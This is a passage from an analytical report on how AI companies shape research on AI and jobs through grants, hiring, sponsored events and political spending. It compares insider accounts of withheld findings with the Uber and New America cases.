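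In June 2026 the company went further and made its own recommendations in its *Economic Policy Framework*, which tied them to the unemployment rate (Anthropic, 2026). At about 5%, it favoured investment accounts for every American, insurance for people who have to take lower-paid work, and training grants. It admitted that the evidence for government retraining was mixed and that short courses linked to particular employers had done better. At about 10%, it wanted longer and more automatic unemployment benefits. For unemployment above any historical peak, it listed a universal basic income, public funds that own shares in AI companies, and taxes on AI use, though it was "not yet ready to advocate specific policies".

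OpenAI made similar proposals in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), suggesting a public wealth fund, a shift in taxes from wages towards capital, and trials of a four-day week at full pay. *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Sam Altman had since met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss giving the public a stake in AI companies. In the same week in June, Amodei suggested paying for a basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains. Google's economists, by contrast, asked only for more research when they announced ATLAS. Anthropic and OpenAI have both proposed income support and taxes that would cost them money, though they would not have to pay until a government acted. Few companies made such proposals in the earlier debates about automation.

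Anthropic also wrote that if unemployment reached about 10%, it would support slowing adoption through rules and incentives to "manage the pace of displacement", provided they applied to every company, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its customers to the others. The point about competition is fair, but 10% is a high threshold. American unemployment has reached it only three times since the Second World War, around 1982, in 2009 and in 2020. Companies that hire less without dismissing anyone, as many of those in Anthropic's interviews were doing, might never push the rate that high. Anthropic recommended that governments also watch wages and the number of people in the workforce, but it did not say what level of either would justify slowing down.

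AI firms' proposals still rarely offer workers bargaining rights. Anthropic's October 2025 list includes organised labour only as a possible partner in running training schemes, and its June framework would give workers no new power to negotiate over how their employer uses AI. OpenAI proposed a formal way for workers to raise such questions with management, which is weaker than a right to bargain. Anthropic's framework would also give tax credits to companies that keep and redeploy workers when they adopt AI. In 1955 the congressional subcommittee on automation recommended that industry pay those costs itself, out of the savings from the machines.

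## Records of funding, hiring and sponsored events

Besides paying economists to write their reports on work, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft fund university researchers, run conferences and advise governments. The industry's founders and investors also finance political campaigns. Much of this leaves public records, such as calls for proposals, staff pages and election filings. These records can show that a company and a scholar were in contact and how far the scholar depends on the company for money or data, but not whether the scholar reached a different conclusion as a result.

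### Small grants and their conditions

Anthropic started its Economic Futures Program in 2025. It offered researchers $10,000 to $50,000 each, $5,000 in Claude API credits, and advice on analysing the Economic Index. Recipients had to share their findings within six months. The suggested questions included how fast AI was creating jobs compared with displacing workers, and how to "accelerate beneficial adoption", which would mean more customers for Anthropic. In its public description of the grants, Anthropic named no judges and claimed no right to review papers before publication.

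When OpenAI launched its Economic Research Exchange in June 2026, it offered each project $25,000 plus $7,500 a month for a research assistant, or $70,000 for a six-month study (OpenAI, 2026). The priority questions in its request for proposals include which occupations are losing work, who is not benefiting from AI, and whether businesses are becoming dependent on AI platforms. These questions suggest that OpenAI was not seeking only flattering results.

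The bigger attraction for researchers is data on how people use OpenAI's products. Those who sign a non-disclosure agreement can study approved usage records, but never the conversations themselves. They design and analyse their studies independently, though they must share interim findings and coordinate publication with OpenAI. The company says this coordination is for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context".

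The first three terms are ordinary. American universities commonly let a sponsor read a paper a month or two before publication to remove confidential information, but don't let it veto the paper. "Appropriate context" is vaguer. Suppose a researcher finds that companies that bought ChatGPT hired fewer graduates. OpenAI might ask for a paragraph noting that hiring had slowed everywhere, which could improve the paper. It might also keep asking for more context until policymakers had turned to other issues. OpenAI described the published terms as preliminary, so the limits would depend on the contract each researcher signs. Publishing that contract alongside the paper would let readers judge how much influence it gave OpenAI.

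Soumaya Keynes, in a Financial Times column that the newspaper Al Bayan ran in Arabic in August 2026, found it unclear how hard it would be for outside researchers to get approval to publish. One researcher told her that OpenAI's grants were too small to make leading academics alter or hide results. That is plausible for the cash, but access to the company's data matters more, because an economist who has built a research programme on OpenAI's records can't continue it elsewhere.

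OpenAI chooses the Exchange's projects, and it told applicants that it might interview those whose ideas matched its economists' current priorities. For a separate set of grants on teenagers, it asked whether a project could produce trustworthy findings "regardless of whether those findings are favorable" to AI companies. OpenAI also asks Exchange applicants for credible evidence, but no Exchange criterion is as explicit about unfavorable findings.

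By August OpenAI had listed 14 projects in the first cohort. One belongs to Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago. He and Emilie Vestergaard had already published evidence from Denmark that chatbots had barely changed workers' pay or hours. That result reassures workers but disappoints investors, so it is hard to guess whether a seller would choose him because of it. The earlier finding provides a baseline for comparison with what he writes using OpenAI's data.

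Microsoft launched its AI Economy Institute in 2025. In *AI Economy Institute* (2025), the company describes the institute as its "flagship think tank" and says its work informs Microsoft's strategy and dealings with policymakers. Under Microsoft's *AI Economy Institute Cohort 3 Open Call*, each project receives $75,000, plus $7,500 or $20,000 for travel depending on where the researchers live. Academic and industry experts review the proposals. Fellows attend regular online meetings and a workshop with Microsoft staff, write a book chapter and submit a journal article. Microsoft says they conduct the research independently. It favours projects that use existing datasets, so its fellows depend less on company records than OpenAI's do.

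Microsoft's influence on the choice of questions was clearest in its second call. In *AI Economy Institute (AIEI) Program*, Microsoft wrote that it had set up the institute "to support the diffusion of AI" in an inclusive and well-researched way. Reviewers scored each proposal from one to five on five criteria, including fit with the institute's mission. An outstanding proposal that doubted whether schools should adopt AI might score 5 on the other four criteria and 1 on fit, for a total of 21. A merely good proposal about removing barriers to adoption would also total 21 if it scored 4 on the other four and 5 on fit. The criterion was therefore unlikely to exclude strong sceptical work, but it could decide between proposals with otherwise similar scores. Microsoft had dropped it by the third call, which judged proposals on method, feasibility, practical use and the applicant's record.

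Work Shift, a publication about education and jobs, reported that the first 14 projects examined how colleges could lead the AI transformation. This focus presents preparing students as the main task, as industry pamphlets did in 1954. But one of the fellows, Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh, had recently led a study of how exposure to AI predicts the risk of unemployment. Microsoft funded him after he had published that study, though a company selling AI might have found the result awkward.

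| Programme | Money per project | Who selects | Data | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 grants | $10,000–50,000 and $5,000 in credits | No judges named | Public index, with advice | Findings due within six months |
| OpenAI Exchange | $25,000 and $7,500 a month | OpenAI | OpenAI's records, under a non-disclosure agreement | Coordinated with OpenAI |
| Microsoft institute | $75,000 and travel | Academic and industry reviewers | Existing datasets preferred | Book chapter and journal article |

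Anthropic and Microsoft build ties with universities through more than research grants. Anthropic gave economists at the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute access to the business version of Claude and training in using it for research. Microsoft told applicants to its second call that consulting work might follow. A professor who hopes for that work has a reason to stay on good terms with the company after the grant ends.

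### Anthropic's $200 million

In June 2026, Anthropic pledged $200 million for research on how society could cope with AI's economic effects. Huamani reported that the company gave few details at the time, and that it also announced a $150 million fellowship programme for early-career professionals who would help spread the benefits of AI across the country. In July, Anthropic said in *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) that it would mostly make grants of $5 million to $30 million and none below $1 million. The fund could pay for about 7 to 40 projects of that size. A $30 million grant would be worth more than half of what IBM gave Harvard over a decade, in today's money.

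Anthropic explained that it had found it hard to manage many small grants. Doctoral students could apply in 2025, but the new fund accepts only universities, research institutes and nonprofits with experience of large field trials.

The researcher's argument that OpenAI's grants were too small to influence anyone's findings is weaker for a $20 million trial, which pays a whole team's salaries for years. Few other funders could replace the money. But a trial involving thousands of people is hard to suppress, especially if the researchers publish their plan before they start. Anthropic also asked for partners who would publicly share what they learned at key milestones.

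Some of the projects Anthropic invited could embarrass a company that sells automation. It offered to fund experiments comparing AI systems designed with workers' organisations with systems that managers impose. It also listed guaranteed jobs for displaced workers, long-term income payments, and studies of taxes on computing power and automation. These go further than anything on IBM's list for Harvard.

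The fund starts from Anthropic's own Economic Policy Framework, though the company also welcomes other ideas. The framework allowed for slowing adoption if unemployment rose far enough, but the research agenda has no project that would test how to do this, beyond asking how various taxes would affect adoption. Researchers could still propose one, and if Anthropic funded it, that would be good evidence that the company was not using the fund to keep attention off the subject. Anthropic has not said who chooses the projects or whether it will see results before publication. Those details would show how independent the fund is better than its size does.

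### A symposium in two cities

Anthropic's Economic Futures Symposium shows how a sponsor can shape an event without writing anyone's speech. The company held it in Washington in September 2025 with Georgetown University's school of public policy, and planned a second for that November with the London School of Economics. In 1964, Harvard planned similar conferences with IBM's money.

Researchers applied to speak by sending a two- or three-page brief. Anthropic asked for proposals on productivity, moves between jobs, taxes or social insurance, each with evidence and a clear path to adoption. It covered the speakers' travel and accommodation, paid them an honorarium, and offered them direct access to policymakers and possible help in carrying out their ideas. Anthropic expected more than a hundred people from government, universities and civil society at the London event, and it chose the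 speakers jointly with the LSE from an open call. After the Washington meeting, it published a selection of the speakers' proposals, according to a list of the company's publications on Granted AI, a site that tracks grants.

The company also asked for ideas that a government or an organisation could adopt within 18 months, which is sensible if officials are in the audience but favours some remedies over others. A state could set up a training grant in that time, but a law giving employees a right to bargain over how their employer uses AI would probably take longer. A scholar who thought bargaining power was the central problem might therefore send a different proposal, or none. Anthropic's own list of policy ideas, published the month after the Washington event, left out bargaining rights.

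None of this shows that Anthropic rejected proposals it disliked. The open call and the LSE's part in the selection are evidence against that. But the company helped choose the speakers and then decided which proposals to publish. Outsiders could check its choices only if the organisers released all the briefs, including the rejected ones, with the authors' permission.

### From unpaid adviser to employee

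Technology companies have long employed economists. In *Economists (and Economics) in Tech Companies*, Athey and Luca (2019) counted hundreds who had joined over the previous five years, many to work on prices and the design of online marketplaces. AI companies now also hire economists to write about the whole economy for the public. Tiku reported that by July 2026 Google had hired Alexander Imas of the University of Chicago, and Anthropic had hired Chad Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia. All three were on leave from their universities. The US Federal Reserve named Jones to a task force on AI the same month, and Anthropic said he would serve as an independent expert.

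Korinek's path is the best documented. In April 2025 Anthropic set up an Economic Advisory Council to guide the research for its index, and he was one of its ten members by May (Anthropic, 2025). The others included Pascual Restrepo of Yale, a leading researcher on how automation affects wages, and Tomas Philipson, who had chaired President Trump's economic advisers. Hendrick (2025) reported in June, in *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI’s Economic Impact on New Council*, that Korinek took no pay for the role, to preserve his independence as a researcher. Korinek saw it as a way to inform the people building AI about its economic consequences.

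Korinek joined Anthropic in 2026. The company announced his appointment when it launched the Anthropic Institute, an internal body led by co-founder Jack Clark that combines the company's economists with the teams that test its models and study how people use them. Korinek heads the institute's research on how AI could transform the economy. He remains co-director of a University of Virginia initiative on the same subject, which runs workshops to help professors in every field plan for AI (Cole 2026, *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*). In September, Anthropic published its scenarios for 2030 with Korinek as first author.

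He refused Anthropic's money to protect his independence, then within about a year took a salary from the company. This shows that he had contact with Anthropic and then depended on it, but it is poor evidence that his views changed. Cole reports that he turned to the economics of AI in 2015 and told the University of Virginia about the shift before it hired him, so he believed the technology was important long before Anthropic existed. The scenarios also include a case in which all the gains go to owners of capital, which a company would not choose as advertising.

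Selection is the better explanation, since Tiku noted that all three professors had already published work on the possible economic benefits of very advanced AI. Comparing Korinek's papers from before 2026 with his later ones on the same questions would show whether his views have changed. One such question is what governments should do when workers' share of income falls.

Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, thinks the mere prospect of working for an AI company can narrow the questions researchers study and the policies they recommend. Speaking to Tiku from his old office at MIT, he said that most of the researchers on that floor had some idea of a future working for Anthropic. He has publicly vowed never to work for a large technology company, partly because a friend on Capitol Hill told him that lawmakers prefer experts with an industry connection.

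The hope of a job at an AI company could influence economists' research without leaving a record, because they need never apply. Casper's claim that this happens is an impression rather than a measurement, and an ambitious young economist might equally win a company's attention by finding something alarming. There is better evidence that access to company data influences research. Keynes cited a recent study which found that European papers using platform companies' data concentrated on consumers more than on subjects such as workers' rights. Researchers could test Casper's claim similarly by comparing the research topics of doctoral students in departments that regularly send graduates to AI companies with those of students elsewhere.

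The companies answer that they have information nobody else has. Anthropic says its institute can report candidly on what only the builders of the most advanced systems know. Clark argues that the institute's research produces better data for the world even when the findings look bad for AI. Chatterji says his team at OpenAI publishes quickly so that policymakers can act in time. Keynes reports that McCrory points to the method his team published in advance for measuring disruption, which would make a bad result hard to hide. She also thinks AI labs share more data than earlier technology companies did.

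Employees may also be able to influence the product, while an outside professor could only recommend changes. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026) reported that McCrory wants to find out whether the company can build AI that complements workers rather than replacing them. "I don't actually know if it's possible or not," he told a Harvard audience in September.

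Molly Kinder, a former Brookings researcher who runs an organisation on AI and workers, agrees with much of this argument and expects the new hires to press for more data. But she told Tiku that few experts both understand the technology and have the public's trust, and that the public loses something if those who join the companies can't speak freely. Several economists have said that their employers stopped them from doing so. The next section examines these claims.

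### Think tanks and trustees

The Brookings Institution, one of the most cited think tanks in Washington, has several links to AI companies. It has disclosed under its articles that Microsoft supported its work on AI and that Amazon gave it unrestricted money, and said that donations did not influence the findings. Korinek was a visiting scholar there when he joined Anthropic's advisory council. Anthropic (2026) announced in July 2026 that Ben Bernanke, a Brookings fellow and former chair of the Federal Reserve, had joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders who own no shares in the company and can appoint most of its board. Tyler Cowen, who chairs the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, also sat on Anthropic's advisory council.

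A journalist who wants an independent comment on AI and jobs may call a think tank and reach someone with a connection to the industry, which the journalist can find out from the disclosures. Such a connection doesn't mean that Brookings or Mercatus has softened its views, and unrestricted money is harder to use for influence than payment for a particular report.

Universities have similar links. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that the physicist Christopher Stubbs joined Anthropic's trust in October, less than three weeks after the dean announced that Stubbs was giving up his post as AI adviser to Harvard's largest faculty. He had helped the faculty obtain access to leading models, including Anthropic's Claude. Because he helped to obtain more than one company's product, the timing is weak evidence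 of favouritism. He remains on the faculty's committee on generative AI.

Some organisations limit their financial dependence on AI companies with a written policy. AVERI, which audits these companies, refuses cash from the leading developers and their executives but accepts API credits from six firms, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI's head, Miles Brundage, once worked for OpenAI. Credits can pay for tests that an auditor could not otherwise afford, so the policy reduces AVERI's dependence but does not remove it.

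Britain is trying public funding. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* reported that the government has set up an AI Economics Institute under the economist Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate. It shares the initials AIEI with Microsoft's institute, so readers could confuse the two in a list of references. More than thirty companies that use AI, including Rolls-Royce and BT, have agreed to give it workplace data, and the institute planned a working group with Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Unlike a chatbot's logs, employers' records could show which jobs disappeared, but the institute will still depend on companies to keep supplying them.

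### Political committees on both sides

The sums in election politics are larger than the early research grants, and the donors want particular laws. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. Much of this went to super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

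Leading the Future, the network behind Build American AI, wants light regulation. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each, and named OpenAI's cofounder Greg Brockman among the major donors. The network's filings in January showed income of $50.8 million, but the group said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. The difference may be pledges, or money for nonprofit affiliates that don't report their donors.

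Public First, on the other side, wants stricter rules, but it too was funded by people who profit from AI. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, and was its only disclosed donor in April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The nonprofit has no legal duty to name its other donors. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). By late June, groups favouring safety rules had spent nearly $28 million and those favouring more freedom for developers had spent $22 million, according to figures that Fortune (2026) took from Transformer.

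Public First Action had raised $80 million by the end of June, a quarter of it from Anthropic. Anthropic's gift is the part most relevant to public expectations. In an article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office posted, a spokesman for the group said that Anthropic had restricted the money to educating the public about AI policy. Such a restriction limits a nonprofit's spending less than it seems to, because a nonprofit that had already planned to spend $20 million of its own on public education could use that sum for other purposes.

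Election advertisements may teach voters little about automation. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), written for the investigative group Bellingcat, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting "MAGA", Donald Trump's movement, while another promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Messages like these can help elect the people who write the rules, but they don't change voters' ideas about jobs.

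*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), published by The Intercept, reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Of that, $21.3 million, or 42%, went on supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI law. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises these figures. Bores lost in June, but he told The Intercept that the spending had helped to "elevate the issue of AI". If he was right, his opponents drew attention to a subject they would have preferred to keep quiet. Sledge also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which a watchdog group says broke the disclosure rules. Even election filings, the most detailed records available, can therefore omit who ultimately received the money.

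### Advertising the question

In July 2026 Anthropic began an advertising campaign claiming that it "invites hard questions" about AI. Tiku described a 90-second commercial that opens on a burning house, with voice-overs from what appear to be real users. One asks what it would mean to work if AI took almost all the jobs.

The National Association of Manufacturers had invented a worried worker in order to answer him, whereas Anthropic used voices that sound real and advertised its openness to their questions. The campaign could raise the fear of mass unemployment among people who had never considered it, while presenting the company as the one that takes it seriously. It appeared in the same month as the research agenda for the $200 million fund. Anthropic has a commercial reason not to interfere with its grantees, because its reputation for welcoming hard questions would suffer if one of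 them said that the company had tried to suppress an answer.

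## Insiders' accounts of research that was held back or reshaped

Unlike grant terms and staff pages, drafts that managers reject leave no public trace, so most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from people who worked inside the organisations. Several have described recent decisions at AI companies, though none has yet published a withheld finding. Emails as well as witness accounts document two older cases, at Uber and at a think tank that Google helped to fund.

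### The economists at OpenAI

In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had grown more guarded about publishing research on the economic harm AI might do. Four unnamed people told the magazine that at least two members of the company's economic research team had quit over this, according to Landymore's *Closed Book*. Wired named one of them, the economist Tom Cunningham. He left in September and told colleagues in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025).

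Several news sites repeated the allegations Wired had reported, under headlines about silencing and self-censorship. But in the words they quoted, Cunningham complained about the team's purpose and did not mention any paper that OpenAI had blocked.

Cunningham is still a good witness, because he was writing to colleagues who knew the facts and could have contradicted him. He had also seen how OpenAI handled a publication, as a co-author of its large study of how people use ChatGPT, which came out the month he left. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reported that he had moved to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A grievance may nevertheless have coloured his message. The four unnamed sources may add less than four independent accounts would, because they could all have been describing the same message or meeting.

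Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to staff in a message seen by Wired that the company should still talk about hard subjects, but that because it puts AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". Staff could take this as a request to solve the problems they found, or as a reason to hold findings back until someone had a solution. A spokesman, Rob Friedlander, told Wired that OpenAI had expanded its economic research since hiring Aaron Chatterji as its first chief economist in 2024. Friedlander and Cunningham could both be right, since a team can take on more subjects while its managers become more selective about what to release. OpenAI could largely settle the question by listing the studies the team began and what became of each.

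Until October 2024 the team of economists belonged to AGI Readiness, a group that advised OpenAI on whether it and the rest of the world were prepared for very capable AI. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI broke up the group when its head, Miles Brundage, left, and the economists then moved under Chatterji. He reports to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, who made his name handling scandals for President Clinton and later worked for Airbnb, according to Gizmodo. Lehane's job includes persuading governments. These reporting lines give Cunningham's phrase some support that doesn't depend on anonymous sources, but they show only who was in a position to interfere.

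When Brundage left OpenAI, he wrote under his own name that so many people now reviewed the company's output, from so many angles, that it was hard for him "to publish on all the topics" he cared about. He added that some limits on publishing are reasonable in a company and that he had helped write OpenAI's. He didn't accuse anyone of hiding a result about jobs.

### Five projects that Lehane reportedly stopped

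In a New York Times article of April 30, 2026, excerpted in New Savanna's *The coming AI-driven workplace apocalypse [We aren't ready]* (2026), the journalist Jasmine Sun wrote that most people she knew in the AI industry thought the typical person was "screwed". If she is right, many of the people building AI are more pessimistic in private than their employers' economists are in their published work. Her impression comes from her acquaintances in San Francisco, so it is weaker evidence than a survey would be.

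Sun also had a more specific story about OpenAI, which the political scientist Kyle Saunders examined in his newsletter. According to Saunders, in *What OpenAI Stopped Studying*, several unnamed people told her that Lehane had killed or sidelined five lines of research:

- AI's effects on the environment
- the gap between men's and women's use of ChatGPT
- the gap between cities and the countryside
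- how ChatGPT steers people's choice of career
- long-run economic forecasts

Lehane answered on the record, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics." Saunders notes that Lehane did not deny dropping some kinds of research, and presented it as a preference about method. Sun's unnamed sources said more bluntly that the rule was to release nothing about a problem until OpenAI had a solution.

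A rule against publishing a problem before there is a remedy would delay some findings much longer than others. Suppose OpenAI's researchers found that ChatGPT steered girls towards lower-paid careers. Engineers might correct that in a few weeks, and the company could then publish the problem and the remedy together. If the researchers found instead that ChatGPT was replacing customer service staff, OpenAI would have no remedy of its own except to sell less of the product. Findings about displacement would therefore be delayed the longest, even if nobody at the company wanted to hide them.

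The evidence doesn't quite support Saunders's conclusion that the company knows what it is suppressing. "Killed or sidelined" could mean that Lehane shelved a finished paper, which would be withholding results. It could also mean that he rejected a proposal, which would be agenda-setting, and in that case nobody at OpenAI knows the answer either. Saunders concedes that nobody outside the company knows what the studies would have found, and that researchers can reasonably disagree about long-run forecasts for such a new technology.

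OpenAI had published research on one of the five subjects. In September 2025 Chatterji, Cunningham and their co-authors reported that about half of ChatGPT's users had typically feminine names, up from 37% at the start of 2024, a favorable finding for the company. Saunders doesn't say what the sidelined project covered, but a later study might have examined a less comfortable question, such as whether women gained less from using ChatGPT at work.

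### What OpenAI has published on job losses since

When Wired's report came out, OpenAI had already acknowledged that AI would eliminate jobs, writing in an October 2025 workforce plan that "some jobs will disappear" (OpenAI, 2025). It gave no numbers in that passage, but it published some in April 2026.

*The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) sorts 921 American occupations by whether AI could do much of the work, whether using it would probably reduce the number of workers needed, and whether a person would still be central to the job. The number of jobs in each group is calculated from a total of about 148 million.

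| Group | Share of jobs | Number of jobs | Fewer workers needed? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | 27 million | Probably | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers |
| Likely to reorganise | 24% | 35 million | Probably | Lawyers, accountants |
| Could grow with AI | 12% | 18 million | Probably not | Tutors, financial advisers |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 68 million | AI can't yet do enough of the work | Electricians, plumbers |

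OpenAI's own classification places 42% of American jobs, or about 62 million, in occupations where AI would probably reduce the number of workers needed. A company determined to hide bad news about employment would be unlikely to have published that. The figure is not a forecast of 62 million job losses, as Richmond repeatedly warned, because the reduction in each occupation could be small.

In Richmond's method, a small change in one estimate can turn a predicted job loss into a gain. He asked GPT-5.4, one of OpenAI's models, to estimate how much more of each occupation's output people would buy if the price fell by 10%. Suppose AI cuts both the price and the labour needed per unit of output by 10%. If sales rise by 8%, as GPT-5.4 estimated for home health aides, employers need 0.9 × 1.08, or about 97%, of their old workforce. If sales rise by 15%, they need 0.9 × 1.15, or almost 104%.

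OpenAI asked its own product, GPT-5.4, how many people it would replace. This is an odd approach, but in the one case that is easy to check, the answer did not favor the company. For teachers, GPT-5.4 estimated that a 10% fall in price would raise demand by 3% to 4.5%, while a published study of Wisconsin teachers put the increase at 7.2%. The model's lower estimate implies that more teaching jobs would be lost.

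Reassurance came mostly from the way people described the results. OpenAI let Axios see the study first, and Axios put the optimistic reading in its headline, *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026). Readers could as easily have taken the 42% as a warning, as many had taken Frey and Osborne's 47%, though the two figures measure different things.

Nine days later OpenAI's global affairs department posted its own summary. Richmond's main findings, at the front of his report, had said that 24% of jobs "may see declining employment". In the equivalent place, OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) described the same jobs as "likely to reorganize". It mentioned further down that AI could reduce the labour needed for some activities. Richmond had also used "reorganize" as the group's name, but the department dropped his plainer wording from the sentence that busy readers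 were most likely to see. This is a mild, documented example of the kind of reshaping that Cunningham's phrase suggests.

The same summary reported that since early 2024 unemployment had risen more in some less-exposed occupations than in those at greatest risk from AI, but warned that this "does not prove" AI was having no effect, because the damage might appear first in hiring or pay. OpenAI has continued to publish in this area. In June, its *Mapping Europe's AI Workforce Opportunity* applied Richmond's method to the European Union, and in November the company released a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork. *Work at the Frontier* summarised the Upwork results as a shift in demand for freelancers, with larger budgets and more hours for projects that involve AI.

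These studies and the grants that OpenAI now offers to outside economists are evidence against the claim that the company avoids the subject. They can't show whether Cunningham was wrong about 2025, because OpenAI may have become more open in response to the criticism.

### Carson's unpublished papers

Brad Carson made a broader accusation in July 2026, telling Tiku that former academics now working in the technology industry had sent him policy papers their employers had barred them from publishing. He declined to name the companies. Carson is a former president of the University of Tulsa, so academics might plausibly confide in him.

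Carson also chairs a super PAC that campaigns for stricter rules on AI, with support from Anthropic and employees of leading AI companies. The claim helps his cause, since a public that distrusts companies' research has more reason to want regulation. It doesn't obviously help his backers, though. Anthropic has recently hired several academics, and because Carson named nobody, he left it under suspicion with the rest. He didn't sound aggrieved, and said he did not really blame the companies, which are "not in the business of truth-telling".

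Carson's claim is at least about particular documents, so it is more precise than Wired's account of a general mood. He apparently has the papers, and their authors could let him release them after leaving their jobs. Until the papers are released, the public cannot tell whether they concern employment, or whether an employer objected to a conclusion, the disclosure of a customer's secret or a badly argued proposal.

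Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publications to census employment records for 42,000 AI researchers over two decades and found that those who moved to industry published less and patented more. This fits Carson's story, but it would also happen if companies gave them other work to do, and few of them would have been studying AI's effects on jobs.

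Carson compared the AI companies with Exxon, which he said would never let its staff write what they wanted about climate change. But Exxon's scientists did publish research on global warming in academic journals in the 1980s. The company later bought newspaper advertisements stressing how uncertain the science was, and far more people saw those than read the research. An AI company could likewise let its economists publish freely and advertise only the reassuring results.

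### The Uber Files

In July 2022 the Guardian and other newspapers began publishing stories based on more than 124,000 leaked Uber documents from 2013 to 2017. Mark MacGann, who had run Uber's lobbying in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, identified himself as the source. Uber sold rides rather than machines, but its software did the work of taxi dispatchers and set the fares. The company needed governments to believe that drivers were better off.

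The Guardian reported that Uber had negotiated a fee of €100,000 with Augustin Landier, an economist in Toulouse, for a study of its French drivers. Landier brought in David Thesmar of the business school HEC Paris. In an email to Uber, Landier said the company could use the planned study directly in its publicity. Uber's staff thought the price was high, but one of them judged the risk low because Uber could help frame the study and would decide which data Landier received.

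No comparable document has emerged from an AI company. Cunningham and Sun's sources described what they believed their managers were doing, while in the Landier emails an employee wrote, before the research began, that controlling the data would protect the company from an unwelcome result. The emails do not show that Landier changed any numbers.

The Financial Times cited the study in a 2016 story about Uber as a way out of France's poor suburbs, with drivers earning about €20 an hour. That figure was not false, but it made the job look attractive by leaving out what drivers paid for their cars. If a driver took in €900 for a 45-hour week and spent €400 on renting, fuelling and insuring the car, he would keep €500, or about €11 an hour, not much above the French minimum wage of €9.67.

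Uber also paid about $100,000 to Alan Krueger, a Princeton economist who had advised President Obama, for a study of American drivers that he wrote with Jonathan Hall of Uber. An academic journal published a version in 2018 and, in 2019, a critique by Janine Berg and Hannah Johnston, who objected to the study's sample, its leading survey questions and its estimate of drivers' earnings. They could find these faults without a leak because Krueger and Hall had published their methods.

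Uber responded to the leak by disowning its former management. Jill Hazelbaker, a senior executive, said the company would make no excuses for past behaviour that conflicted with its present values, and asked the public to judge it on the previous five years. The economists' defence is that they did not hide the connection. One of the French study's three authors worked for Uber, and Krueger, who died in 2019, stated in his paper that he was a consultant to the company when he wrote the first draft. Readers could therefore have known that Uber was involved, but not what its staff expected in return for the money.

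### Google and New America

Barry Lynn, a critic of Google, ran the Open Markets programme at the think tank New America, which studied monopolies. The New York Times reported in August 2017 that Google, its chairman Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation had given New America more than $21 million since 1999. Schmidt had chaired the think tank's board until 2016.

In June 2017 the European Union fined Google €2.4 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Lynn posted a statement praising the fine and urging American regulators to follow. According to the Times, Schmidt told New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, that he was displeased. The statement disappeared from the website and reappeared a few hours later. Within days Slaughter told Lynn that his team of about ten people would have to leave.

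In emails seen by the Times, Slaughter told Lynn that the decision was "in no way based on the content of your work", but accused him of "imperiling the institution as a whole". A year earlier, before a conference on monopolies that Lynn had organised, she had asked him to think about how he was endangering his colleagues' funding while New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google. The conference went ahead.

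Google denied any part in the split and said it respected the independence of the groups it funds, even when it disagrees with them. New America said its donors had no influence over its research. Slaughter said the split happened because Lynn had broken the institution's standards of openness and collegiality. She first called the story false, then said the facts were largely right but the interpretation was wrong.

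Both denials may be accurate in a narrow sense, since a president who knows that one programme's work may cost other programmes their funding doesn't need a threat from the donor to act against it. Lynn had a grievance, but that does little to weaken the case against New America, which rests mostly on Slaughter's own emails.

Lynn's team continued its research as the independent Open Markets Institute, and the dispute brought that research far more attention than his statement alone would have. Any lasting effect would be on the people who stayed at New America. In May 2017 New America and Bloomberg had published a commission's scenarios for the future of work. There is no sign that Google interfered with them, but anyone at New America who later wanted to criticise Google over automation would have known what had happened to Lynn.

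### Unwelcome findings that companies did publish

Insiders who complain are a small and unusual group, since employees who leave angry are more likely to talk to reporters than those who are content with their company's review process. The accounts above should therefore be compared with what companies have released against their apparent interest.

Anthropic has released more unfavorable research about AI than other firms. Saunders mentions its study of people who let Claude make personal decisions for them and later regretted it, and an experiment in which junior engineers who used AI finished their tasks little faster and understood the work less well. Anthropic also released scenarios for 2030 by Korinek and colleagues, in which nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in the extreme case, and interviews in which two-thirds of its customers said that AI was reducing their hiring.

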